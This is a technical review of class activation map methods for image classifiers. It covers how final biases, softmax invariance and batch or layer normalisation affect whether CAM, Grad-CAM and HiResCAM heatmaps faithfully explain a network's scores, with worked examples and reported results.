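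### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

VGG16, one of the networks Grad-CAM was designed for, has a flattened head with three fully connected layers. The effective weights differ between cells of the feature maps, and the leftover offset varies with the image. *Grad-CAM* presents its channel weight as a "partial linearization" of everything after the feature maps. The method appealed because it didn't require rebuilding the network. Replacing VGG16's head with GAP raised the top-1 classification error by about three percentage points.

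Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested such maps on a VGG16 modified so that part of the correct answer is known in advance. They removed its last max pooling layer, which left a final grid of 14×14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid at zero, so nothing in those rows can affect the score. They then trained the rest of the network on ImageNet.

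The part of the photograph that cannot affect the network's output is smaller than nine rows out of 14, because the cells higher up also depend on pixels below their own patch. Tracing these dependencies back to the input leaves an unused strip of 54 pixel rows out of 224, or 24% of the image. The network still classified reasonably well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to the fact that ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

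They also proved a result for a simpler network: one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling over small blocks, and a single linear layer on the flattened result. The linear weights for the lower half are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, as in a network before training. The expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any position is then at least

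$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before max pooling, $h' \times w'$ is their size after it, and $\lVert m\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values under the filter. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the half that cannot affect the network's output.

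The proof starts from Grad-CAM's weight for a channel, which in this network is an average of random linear weights and zeros, so it is random with mean zero. The map's value at a position is the sum of the activations there, each multiplied by its channel's weight, so it also has mean zero. The expected value becomes positive only when Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, as it usually does before display. The theorem is still damaging, because the expected value depends only on the activity at a position and not on whether the network uses that position.

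Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an untrained network and assumes a single linear layer. They add that a single linear layer has been the dominant choice since ResNet. But the theorem does not carry over to a ResNet, which pools before that layer. All cells of a channel then share one weight, so setting weights to zero there cannot hide the lower half of the image.

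The test of the trained VGG16 used two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In the first set, the top 170 pixel rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same kind of animal. The second set consists of generated pictures of one animal stacked on another, cropped so that the lower one lies mostly in the blind strip. Each map's score is the L2 norm of the blind strip divided by the L2 norm of the whole map, after the map is enlarged to the size of the image. A map with no activity in the strip scores 0%, and a uniform map would score about 49%.

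| Method | How it weights the features | Pasted photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient of the channel | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Mean positive gradient, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Output when the channel masks the image | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in score without the channel | 21.0% | 20.8% |
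| Opti-CAM | Search for weights that maximise the score of the masked image | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern shared by the channels | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results vary considerably between images (±13.4 points for Grad-CAM on the pasted photographs), so the small gaps between Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM mean little. The gap between HiResCAM and the other seven methods comes from how they weight features. The other seven give each channel one weight for the whole grid, so a channel that is active in the bottom rows adds to the map there whenever its weight is positive. Even Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do this, although they use no gradients and run the network again on altered inputs. HiResCAM multiplies the features in the bottom nine rows by their own gradients, which are zero because the weights leading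 out of those rows are zero.

HiResCAM's score of zero therefore follows from the design of the network, as it did in Draelos and Carin's comparison. The map is still not exact here, because the hidden layers cause interactions and a leftover offset. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that the enlarged HiResCAM map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the network's score. Pixels in the strip between can still affect the score through the cells above them, so a blank area in the heatmap does not prove that the network didn't use that part of the photograph.

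## The final bias and the softmax

The linear layer at the end of a ResNet adds a bias $b_c$ to each class score, which the proof for GAP and one linear layer left out. With the bias back in place, the logit is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) + b_c$$

so the map is exact up to a constant, which anyone with the trained network can read from the last layer.

The bias is also the class's logit when every value in the final feature maps is zero, so in terms of Shapley values, the payoff of the empty group is now $b_c$ instead of zero. Each cell's share is still $M_c(x,y)/N$, but the shares add up to $s_c - b_c$, which is everything the features add to the score.

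### Two arguments for leaving the bias out

Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it hardly affected classification in networks trained on ImageNet. The bias may matter more in networks trained on other data.

A bias is especially useful when some classes are much more common than others. For example, *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* uses a training set of ankle X-rays with 406 images without a fracture and 39 with the rarest type. If the images didn't help a network distinguish these two classes, its best prediction would be their relative frequencies. The logits would then have to differ by ln(406/39), or about 2.3, and the biases can supply that difference directly. The paper's training procedure gives images of rare classes more weight, which reduces the difference needed.

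Draelos and Carin leave the bias in the network and argue that it does not affect the map. The bias does not depend on the features, so it adds nothing to the gradient that HiResCAM uses. They also think the map should exclude the bias, because a map explains one class's score for one particular image and the bias is the same for every image.

This argument holds for locating the evidence for a class. The final bias has no location because, unlike the batch normalisation offset, it is added after the pooling. Setting a cell's features to zero changes the logit by $M_c(x,y)/N$ whatever the bias is. But the argument fails when someone uses the maps to compare classes.

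Take the 2×2 example again, in which the first channel has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and the second 0, 0, 2, 2. Suppose the weights 2 and −1 belong to the class "dog", and add a class "cat" with weights 0.5 and 0. The two maps are

$$M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with means of 1 and 0.5. Without biases, the network predicts a dog with a probability of 62%. If dog has a bias of 0 and cat a bias of 1, the logits become 1 and 1.5, and the network predicts a cat with a probability of 62%. Neither map has changed. The class with the weaker map wins, and the reason is not in either map.

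The biases are the same for every image, but they change the prediction for only some images. In the example, they change it whenever the mean of the dog map exceeds that of the cat map by less than 1. When the gap is larger, the network predicts dog with or without the biases.

A similar problem can arise with a single class. Networks that decide on each class separately usually pass each logit through a sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is above 50% when the logit is positive. If a class has a bias of −3 and its map has a mean of 2, the logit is −1 and the probability is 27%. The map's mean is positive, but too small to outweigh the bias.

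### Three ways to handle the bias

Training without a final bias, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes the map exact. Deleting the bias from a trained network also makes the map exact, but it changes the network's predictions. In the example, the prediction changes from cat back to dog.

Even when a network is trained without a bias, its map can contain a part that doesn't depend on the image. Suppose one channel has the value 1 in every cell of every image. Its weight for a class then works like a bias, and the CAM formula adds that weight to every cell of the map. Real channels are rarely this constant. But the channels that a ResNet pools are never negative, so most of them have a positive average over many images, and the network can combine them into an approximate bias.

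A second option is to spread the bias evenly by adding $b_c$ to every cell, as Karjauv does. The cat map becomes 3, 1, 1, 1, and its mean is 1.5, the same as the logit. But three of these cells contain no evidence for a cat, and setting their features to zero leaves the cat logit unchanged. Setting the top left cell's features to zero lowers the logit by 0.5, whereas its new entry implies a fall of 0.75. The even split is also arbitrary, since adding 4 to the bottom right cell and nothing to the others would give the same mean.

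Spreading the bias does no harm if the network only uses the result to compute a score. *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* adds the bias to every cell and then replaces GAP with a weighted mean. The weights $a(x,y)$ come from a softmax over the cells, so they add up to 1. Adding the same number to every cell does not change them, and the bias comes out of the sum as the same constant as before:

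$$\sum_{x,y} a(x,y)\,\big(M_c(x,y) + b_c\big) = \sum_{x,y} a(x,y)\,M_c(x,y) + b_c$$

It becomes misleading only when someone reads the individual cells as evidence.

The remaining option is to report the bias beside the map. The explanation for the cat is then a map of 2, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5, plus a bias of 1. This requires no retraining, each cell's entry still gives the effect of removing that cell, and readers can see that the network predicted a cat because of the bias. This is the best of the three options for an existing network, although it adds one number per class to the explanation.

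### The softmax leaves the maps undetermined

Even a network without biases can have an exact map that does not explain its prediction, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a number $t$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^t$, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides each exponential by the sum of them all.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, work out what this means for class activation maps. Add a number $d_k$ to the weight of channel $k$ for every class. All the logits then change by the same amount, $\sum_k d_k \bar{A}_k$, so no probability changes for any image. But every map changes by the pattern

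$$D(x,y) = \sum_k d_k A_k(x,y)$$

In the example, adding 0 to both classes' weights for the first channel and 2 to their weights for the second has this effect:

| | Original weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dog map | 8, 0, −2, −2 | 8, 0, 2, 2 |
| Cat map | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 4, 4 |
| Logits for dog and cat, with biases 0 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 | 3 and 3.5 |
| Probabilities for dog and cat | 38% and 62% | 38% and 62% |
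| Dog map minus cat map | 6, 0, −2, −2 | 6, 0, −2, −2 |

The peak of the cat map moves from the top left cell to the bottom row, although the two networks give the same probabilities for every image. Each map accounts for its own network's cat logit exactly, up to the same constant, but part of that logit doesn't affect the prediction.

Oh and Noh describe two distortions that result from this invariance. In an "additive logit shift", a channel gains weight for all classes, so the map becomes brighter wherever that channel is active. In a "sign collapse", the shift is negative and large enough to turn positive weights negative, so regions that the map used to highlight disappear.

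*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* had made a related objection in 2021. If a network adds the same constant to every cell of every class's map, its probabilities stay the same, but the heatmap changes if it is made by dropping negative values and dividing by the maximum. The paper notes that rescaling each map by its minimum and maximum removes the constant. This rescaling does not remove Oh and Noh's shift, because $D$ varies from cell to cell.

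In practice, the maps are less arbitrary than this algebra suggests, because the usual training method favours one version of the weights. The standard loss for a softmax classifier is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the weight $w_k^c$ is

$$(p_c - y_c)\,\bar{A}_k$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Over all classes, the $p_c$ and the $y_c$ each add up to 1, so the gradients for one channel add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a channel's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls this sum towards zero.

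A network trained this way ends up close to the version in which each channel's weights average to zero over the classes. Subtracting each channel's average weight from its weight for every class gives that version exactly. The resulting map shows how a class's evidence differs from the average over all classes. On ImageNet, the map for a dog breed compares it with 999 other classes, most of which are implausible for the image.

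### The difference between two maps

Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the ambiguity, because both maps contain the same $D$. The mean of the difference also has a direct relation to the probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = s_a - s_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\big(M_a(x,y) - M_b(x,y)\big) + (b_a - b_b)$$

A difference map therefore explains the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities exactly, up to a constant equal to the difference between their biases. Unlike a single logit, this ratio depends only on the network's predictions. Adding the same amount to every class's bias changes neither the ratio nor the constant.

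In the example, the difference map for dog against cat is 6, 0, −2, −2. Its mean is 0.5, so the dog would score slightly higher without the biases. The difference between the biases is −1, which brings the total to −0.5 and makes cat the prediction. The ratio of the dog's probability to the cat's is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, which matches 38% to 62%.

A cell can also have a different sign in the difference map than in a class's own map. The top left cell is the only positive cell in the cat map, but it counts against the cat in the comparison because it raises the dog's score four times as much. A difference map shows why the network preferred one class to another, so the user has to choose the second class. The runner-up is often a natural choice.

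The subtraction must come before any rescaling. If we first set the negative values to zero and divide each map by its maximum, the dog and cat maps both become 1, 0, 0, 0, and their difference is zero everywhere.

### Explaining the probability directly

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can also start from the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. Cai proves that the resulting map is a weighted sum of difference maps. For GAP and one linear layer, and up to the factor $1/N$, it is

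$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(M_c - M_k)$$

where $k$ now runs over the other classes. Rivals with a high probability count the most. For the cat, the result is about −1.4, 0, 0.5, 0.5. The bottom cells add nothing to the cat's score, but they raise its probability by lowering the dog's score.

The shift $D$ cancels here too, but the map is not exact, since its mean is −0.12 and the probability of a cat is 0.62. The softmax is nonlinear, so each cell's effect on the probability depends on the other cells, and no exact map of the probability exists for this head.

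Cai illustrates the advantage of using the probability with a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. On a ResNet-18, the Grad-CAM map for the tiger cat's logit also highlights the boxer, but the map for the cat's probability does not. The drawback is that when the network is very confident, the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, and so is every term in the sum. The same network recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the map for the probability did not highlight the animal. A difference map between two logits avoids this problem because it does not multiply by the probabilities.

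Cai's solution is a target called ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class), which adds the logarithm of the probability to the logit:

$$s_c + \ln p_c$$

Its map, again up to the factor $1/N$, is

$$M_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(M_c - M_k)$$

When the network is very confident, the sum almost vanishes and the ordinary map remains, so the axolotl is visible again. But the ordinary map still contains $D$, so ReST brings back the ambiguity that the logarithm of the probability avoids on its own. Shifting the weights changes the ReST map for the cat from about −0.3, 0, 0.8, 0.8 to about −0.3, 0, 4.8, 4.8, although the network makes the same predictions.

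ReST works well on the tiger cat and axolotl pictures, but Cai's main experiments do not test whether it is better in general. Apart from an ablation study, they all use ReST, so they compare ways of making the map from the same target.

### Networks that output a map of probabilities

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* changes the network itself so that its map consists of probabilities. The method, CALM (class activation latent mapping), puts two branches on top of the shared features. One branch estimates how likely each cell is to contain the cue for recognising the image, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all cells. The other estimates the class probabilities at each cell. The map for a class is the product of the two at each cell, and the sum of the map over all cells is the probability of that class.

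For instance, suppose a grid has two cells, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of containing the cue. If the probability of "dog" is 0.9 in the first cell and 0.2 in the second, the map's entries are 0.63 and 0.06, and the network's probability for a dog is 0.69. The map adds up to the network's probability, and a common shift in the logits cannot affect it. However, it does not meet the cell-by-cell condition for an exact map, because the first branch's values must add up to 1, so changing the features in one cell can change the entries for all the others.

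The paper tested CALM on photographs of 191 pairs of bird species that differ in one to three body parts. For each pair, it subtracted one species' map from the other's and used average precision to measure how well the result picked out the parts that differ. Average precision is higher when the relevant pixels have the largest values. CALM scored 34.3% with one training method and 27.3% with another, compared with 29.6% for CAM.

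The comparison does not show whether CALM is better than the difference map defined above. The paper defines the CAM map as rescaled to between 0 and 1, separately for each class. Subtracting such maps does not cancel $D$, and it can erase a real difference, as the dog and cat example shows.

CALM also requires training a different network, which can be less accurate. On ImageNet, the two training methods reached 70.4% and 70.6% accuracy, against 74.5% for the ordinary network. On the birds, the method with the better maps reached 71.8%, slightly above the ordinary network's 70.6%, but the other method reached only 59.6%. CAPE, a 2024 reformulation of CAM, is also meant to produce maps whose values measure contributions to the class probabilities and can be compared between classes.

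### A separate sigmoid head for the map

Oh and Noh keep the trained classifier and add a second head that is used only to produce maps. The new head has the same structure as the original but starts with new weights, and the feature maps and original head stay fixed while it trains. It applies a sigmoid to each logit, treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes the sigmoid outputs, whereas it would leave a softmax's output unchanged.

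Each training image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others. To balance this on ImageNet, Oh and Noh weight positive examples 999 times as heavily as negative ones. When the network classifies a new image, the softmax head determines the class and the sigmoid head provides the weights for that class's map, with negative weights set to zero. For a ResNet-50, the second head increased the number of weights by 8% and the training time from about 58 hours to 71.

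The resulting map does not explain the logit behind the prediction, because the two heads have different weights. With the negative weights included, the map would explain the sigmoid head's own logit exactly, up to a constant, but setting them to zero breaks that relation too. For example, if the sigmoid head's weights for "dog" were 2 and −1, and both feature maps had a mean of 1, replacing −1 with 0 would raise the mean of the class activation map from 1 to 2.

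Oh and Noh tested the maps on 200 bird species and 196 car models. They multiplied each image by its map and measured the average drop in the network's confidence; a smaller drop is better. With plain CAM on a ResNet-50, the sigmoid head reduced the drop from 44.17% to 13.86% for birds and from 48.86% to 3.77% for cars. On a VGG-16, it reduced the drop from 45.36% to 37.20% for birds but increased it from 31.45% to 43.58% for cars.

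Even the large improvements are hard to attribute to the removal of the softmax. CAM and Grad-CAM should give the same heatmap on a ResNet-50, yet with the softmax in place their drops for cars were 48.86% and 29.53%. In the ImageNet experiments, the ResNet-50 used for CAM had a classification accuracy of 73.89% and the one used for Grad-CAM 69.01%, so they were trained separately. If the networks for cars were also trained separately, differences in training alone can shift the drop by almost 20 percentage points.

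The measure also gives better scores to maps that highlight a large area. Cai points out that a map with equal values almost everywhere gets a nearly perfect average drop without explaining anything. A ResNet's final features are never negative, so setting negative weights to zero can only raise the values in the map. Some of the improvement may therefore come from broader highlights.

An ablation on ImageNet separates the sigmoid from the removal of negative weights. Oh and Noh measured how often a box drawn from the map overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5, given the correct class:

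| Weights used for the map | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax head, ordinary CAM | 60.80% | 59.54% |
| Sigmoid head, negative weights kept | 50.22% | 53.92% |
| Sigmoid head, negative weights set to zero | 62.68% | 59.57% |

The sigmoid head alone located objects less accurately than ordinary CAM, and it matched or slightly outperformed CAM only after its negative weights were removed. The ablation does not test the softmax head with its negative weights set to zero, so it cannot show how much the sigmoid contributes to the final result.

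## Batch normalisation in the last block

Like the final bias, batch normalisation (step 2 in the list of a ResNet's last operations) can add a constant to each class score, but no layer stores this constant as a single number. Whether a class activation map includes it depends on where the user takes the feature maps from.

### A fixed scale and offset for each channel

Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's mean from every value and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a trained number $\gamma_k$ and adds another trained number $\beta_k$. Once training is over, the mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ are saved values. If the convolution before the layer outputs $u_k(x,y)$, the normalised value is

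$$\gamma_k\,\frac{u_k(x,y)-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Only $u_k(x,y)$ still depends on the image, so the formula shortens to

$$g_k\,u_k(x,y)+o_k,\qquad g_k=\frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}},\qquad o_k=\beta_k-g_k\mu_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the scale and $o_k$ is the offset. *Batch Normalization* makes the same rearrangement when it converts a trained network for inference, with one scale and one offset for each feature map. For example, if $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are both 1, the saved mean is 0 and the saved variance is 4, then the scale is 0.5 and the offset is 1.

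The offset can be large even when $\beta_k$ is zero, because it also contains the saved mean. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* counts these saved means as "implicit biases" and reports that in practical networks they are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

### Taking the map before or after the layer

Suppose for now that the normalised values go straight into the pooling, with no skip connection or ReLU in between. The logit is then

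$$s_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c g_k\,u_k(x,y)+\sum_k w_k^c o_k+b_c$$

The middle term is a hidden class bias. It is the same for every image but generally differs between classes.

A map made from the normalised values includes the offsets, so the proof for GAP and one linear layer applies unchanged. A map made from the convolution's output contains only the first term. If it uses the weights $w_k^c g_k$, it is exact up to a constant, which is the hidden class bias plus the final bias.

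Take one channel with four cells, a scale of 0.5, an offset of 1, a class weight of 2 and no final bias:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution output | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 3, −3, −3, −3 |
| Normalised values | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Logit | 2 | 0.5 |
| Map from the normalised values | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 5, −1, −1, −1 |
| Map from the convolution output | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 3, −3, −3, −3 |
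| Mean of the map from the convolution output | 0 | −1.5 |
| Missing from that map | 2 | 2 |

The missing 2 is the class weight times the offset.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the right weights here automatically, because the gradient is multiplied by the scale as it passes back through the normalisation. The plain CAM formula omits this scale. Multiplying the convolution output by the class weight of 2 gives maps with means of 0 and −3, so the errors are 2 and 3.5, and the map is no longer exact even up to a constant. With many channels, the plain formula also weights the channels incorrectly relative to each other, and a channel with a negative scale gets the wrong sign. It is easy to make this mistake when following the usual instruction to use "the last convolutional layer".

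As with the final bias, the omission matters most when someone compares classes. Suppose a second class has a weight of −1 for the same channel. Its logit for the first image is −1, and the network gives the first class a probability of 95%. But the maps computed from the convolution output have a mean of zero for both classes, so the classes look tied.

In the example, the two kinds of map differ by 2 in every cell, so the map from the normalised values spreads the hidden bias evenly over the grid. FullGrad makes the same split by giving the bias a separate map, with 2 in every cell on the scale where cell values average to the logit.

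Each map correctly predicts the result of a different experiment. Setting the first cell's normalised value to zero lowers the logit by 5/4. Setting its convolution output to zero lowers the logit by only 3/4, because the offset stays in place. The choice of map can also change which cells a viewer sees. In the first image, the third cell has the value 1 in one map and −1 in the other, so a heatmap without negative values shows that cell for only one of the maps.

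In an actual ResNet, the missing amount also varies between images, because the ReLU removes the offset wherever it sets a cell to zero.

### Folding the layer into the convolution

A convolution followed by a fixed scale and offset is itself a convolution, so the two layers can merge into one. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the new filter weights and bias as

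$$W'_k=g_kW_k,\qquad b'_k=g_k(b_k-\mu_k)+\beta_k$$

With a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 1, a filter with weights 4 and −2 and no bias becomes one with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1. The network still computes the same function and needs no retraining.

The last convolution in a ResNet has no bias because, as *Batch Normalization* explains, subtracting the mean cancels any constant that the convolution adds, and $\beta_k$ replaces it. Folding the normalisation into the convolution gives the convolution a bias equal to the offset $o_k$. Its output is then the normalised value, so a map made from it includes the hidden class bias. In the example, the map for the first image changes from 3, 1, −1, −3 to 5, 3, 1, −1.

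Following the instruction to use the last convolutional layer can therefore produce different heatmaps for two networks that always give the same scores. Pahde and colleagues discuss implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. A map made from internal values isn't guaranteed to meet this requirement, so anyone who publishes one should state whether the values come from before or after the normalisation.

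Some networks normalise before a convolution instead of after it. The normalisation layer then merges with the convolution that follows, and its offsets pass through the convolution's filters. Pahde and colleagues point out that padding, a border of zeros around the grid that lets the filter cover the edge cells, complicates this. The zeros are added after the normalisation, so they carry no offset. With an offset of 1 and a 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1, the offset adds 9 to an interior cell, 6 to an edge cell and 4 to a corner cell. On a 7×7 grid, this affects 24 of the 49 cells. The amounts are the same for every image, but an ordinary convolution cannot store them because it has only one bias per filter.

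DenseNets need another step because they apply batch normalisation, a ReLU and pooling, in that order, before the final linear layer. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalisation and the ReLU by moving the ReLU's threshold from zero to the input that the normalisation maps to zero. With a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 1, that input is −2, so the new function raises everything below −2 to −2. The normalisation then comes after this function and can merge with the final linear layer, where the offsets become part of the bias.

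### A network left in training mode

Everything so far assumes that the network uses its saved statistics. In training mode, it instead computes each channel's mean and variance over every cell of every image in the current batch, as *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* (2018) describes. PyTorch networks start in training mode and stay there until someone switches them to evaluation mode, which is easy to forget when writing a program that makes heatmaps.

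Take the two images in the table, with $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ both equal to 1. With the saved mean of 0 and variance of 4, their logits are 2 and 0.5. The results in training mode are different:

| Images in the batch | Logit of the first image | Logit of the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | 2 | 2 |
| Both together | 2.59 | 1.41 |

When an image is alone in the batch, subtracting the batch mean gives each channel a mean of zero, and adding $\beta_k$ makes the pooled value $\beta_k$. Without a ReLU or a skip connection, every image then gets the same logits. Their gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the convolution output would be blank. In a complete ResNet, the later operations usually prevent this, but the scores still depend on the other images in the batch.

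Comparing the map's mean with the logit does not reveal the mistake, because a map made from the normalised values still averages to the wrong logit that the network has just computed. A better check is to run an image once alone and once with others, since its logits should agree to within rounding error. In PyTorch, each run in training mode also updates the saved statistics by default, so making heatmaps this way can change the network's later predictions.

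### Normalisation by the image's own statistics

Layer normalisation and group normalisation compute the mean and variance from each image separately. Layer normalisation computes them across the image's channels, while group normalisation divides the channels into groups and computes them over all channels and cells of each group. After training, $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are fixed as before, but the mean and variance still change with every image. These layers therefore have no fixed scale and offset that could be folded into a convolution.

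If such a layer comes before the feature maps used for the CAM, the map is as exact as before. A map computed from the output of the preceding convolution leaves out part of the logit, and the amount varies between images. If the channel from the example is in a group of its own, both images have a logit of 2, for the same reason as an image alone in training mode. With each image's own mean and variance held constant, the maps from the convolution output have means of 0 and about −1.15, so they leave out 2 and about 3.15.

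The difficulty is greater in ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks with design features borrowed from transformers, because it normalises after the pooling. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* has average pooling, then layer normalisation across the channels, then a linear layer with a bias. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced the design, reports that training became unstable after a change to the layers that shrink the grid, and that extra normalisation layers, including the one after the pooling, helped to stabilise it.

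Let $m$ and $\rho$ be the mean and standard deviation of the pooled values $\bar{A}_k$ across the channels. The logit is

$$s_c=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_k w_k^c\gamma_k\,(\bar{A}_k-m)+\sum_k w_k^c\beta_k+b_c$$

Only the division by $\rho$ is nonlinear. Subtracting the mean across channels is linear, so it gives the same result before the pooling, in each cell separately. If we hold $\rho$ at its value for the image, we can therefore recover a map:

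$$M_c(x,y)=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_k w_k^c\gamma_k\,\big(A_k(x,y)-m(x,y)\big)$$

where $m(x,y)$ is the mean across the channels at that cell. The mean of this map differs from the logit by $\sum_k w_k^c\beta_k+b_c$, which is the same for every image.

For example, take four channels on a grid of two cells, with the values 6, 2, 0, 0 in the first cell and 0, 4, 2, 2 in the second. The pooled values are 3, 3, 1, 1, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Let every $\gamma_k$ be 1, every $\beta_k$ and the final bias be 0, and the class weights be 2, 0, 0, 0. The logit is then 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. Three ways of making a map give different answers:

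| Map | First cell | Second cell | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM formula | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, times the number of cells | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Map with $\rho$ held constant | 8 | −4 | 2 |

The zero in the second row arises because doubling all the features doubles both $\bar{A}_k-m$ and $\rho$, which leaves the logit unchanged apart from the negligible effect of $\epsilon$. The values of a HiResCAM map add up to the rate at which the logit changes when all features grow in proportion, and that rate is zero. Grad-CAM gives the same map because the pooling comes first. On the final feature maps of a ConvNeXt, the maps from both methods therefore average almost exactly zero for every image and class, whatever the score. *Batch Normalization* had raised a related objection to statistics from a single example, that they discard the absolute scale of the activations.

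The map with $\rho$ held constant isn't strictly exact, since $\rho$ depends on all the cells. Setting the first cell to zero lowers the logit by 4.83, not the 4 the map implies. Setting the second to zero raises it by 1.27 instead of 2. Setting both to zero lowers it by 2, which differs from the sum of the separate changes, so no exact map exists for this head. But each image has a single positive $\rho$, shared by all cells and classes, so it affects only the overall size of the map's values. Their signs and relative sizes are calculated cell by cell. A heatmap divided by its own maximum therefore looks the same whatever the value of $\rho$.

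### Batch normalisation in relevance propagation

Most measurements of how batch normalisation affects explanations concern layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the logit and works back through the network, dividing each value's share among its inputs until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. It is designed to keep the total the same from layer to layer, as an exact class activation map does for the last step.

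Many LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, so their results can depend on whether the batch normalisation is a separate layer. Suppose a filter has weights 3 and −1 and both inputs are 1, which gives an output of 2. Batch normalisation with a scale of −0.5 and an offset of 2 changes that output to 1. A rule that uses only positive weights and skips the normalisation assigns all the relevance to the first input, although that input lowered the normalised value by 1.5. If the normalisation is folded into the filter, the weights become −1.5 and 0.5, and the same rule assigns all the relevance to the second input, which raised the value by 0.5.

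Earlier work often skipped the normalisation in this way. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared skipping with folding on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Folding made the object stand out more clearly from the background in the photographs, but made little difference for a convolutional network on the digits. Fully connected networks with batch normalisation classified more than 97% of the digits correctly, but their heatmaps were unusable with either method. Guillemot and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and expected a good one to highlight what a person would, so their results are weak evidence of faithfulness.

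Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of folding in pretrained networks, using up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They tested two standard combinations of LRP rules, α2β1 and ε+, and Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to an LRP rule that ignores negative contributions. The table shows two of their measures, without and with folding. The faithfulness score is the average fall in the network's output as the test blurs regions of the image, starting with the most relevant. The other is the share of the relevance inside the box around the object. Higher values are better for both.

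| Network | Method | Faithfulness | Relevance inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Excitation Backprop | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
| | LRP α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| | LRP ε+ | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | Excitation Backprop | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| | LRP α2β1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| | LRP ε+ | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Excitation Backprop | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
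| | LRP α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| | LRP ε+ | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | Excitation Backprop | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 |
| | LRP α2β1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 |
| | LRP ε+ | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

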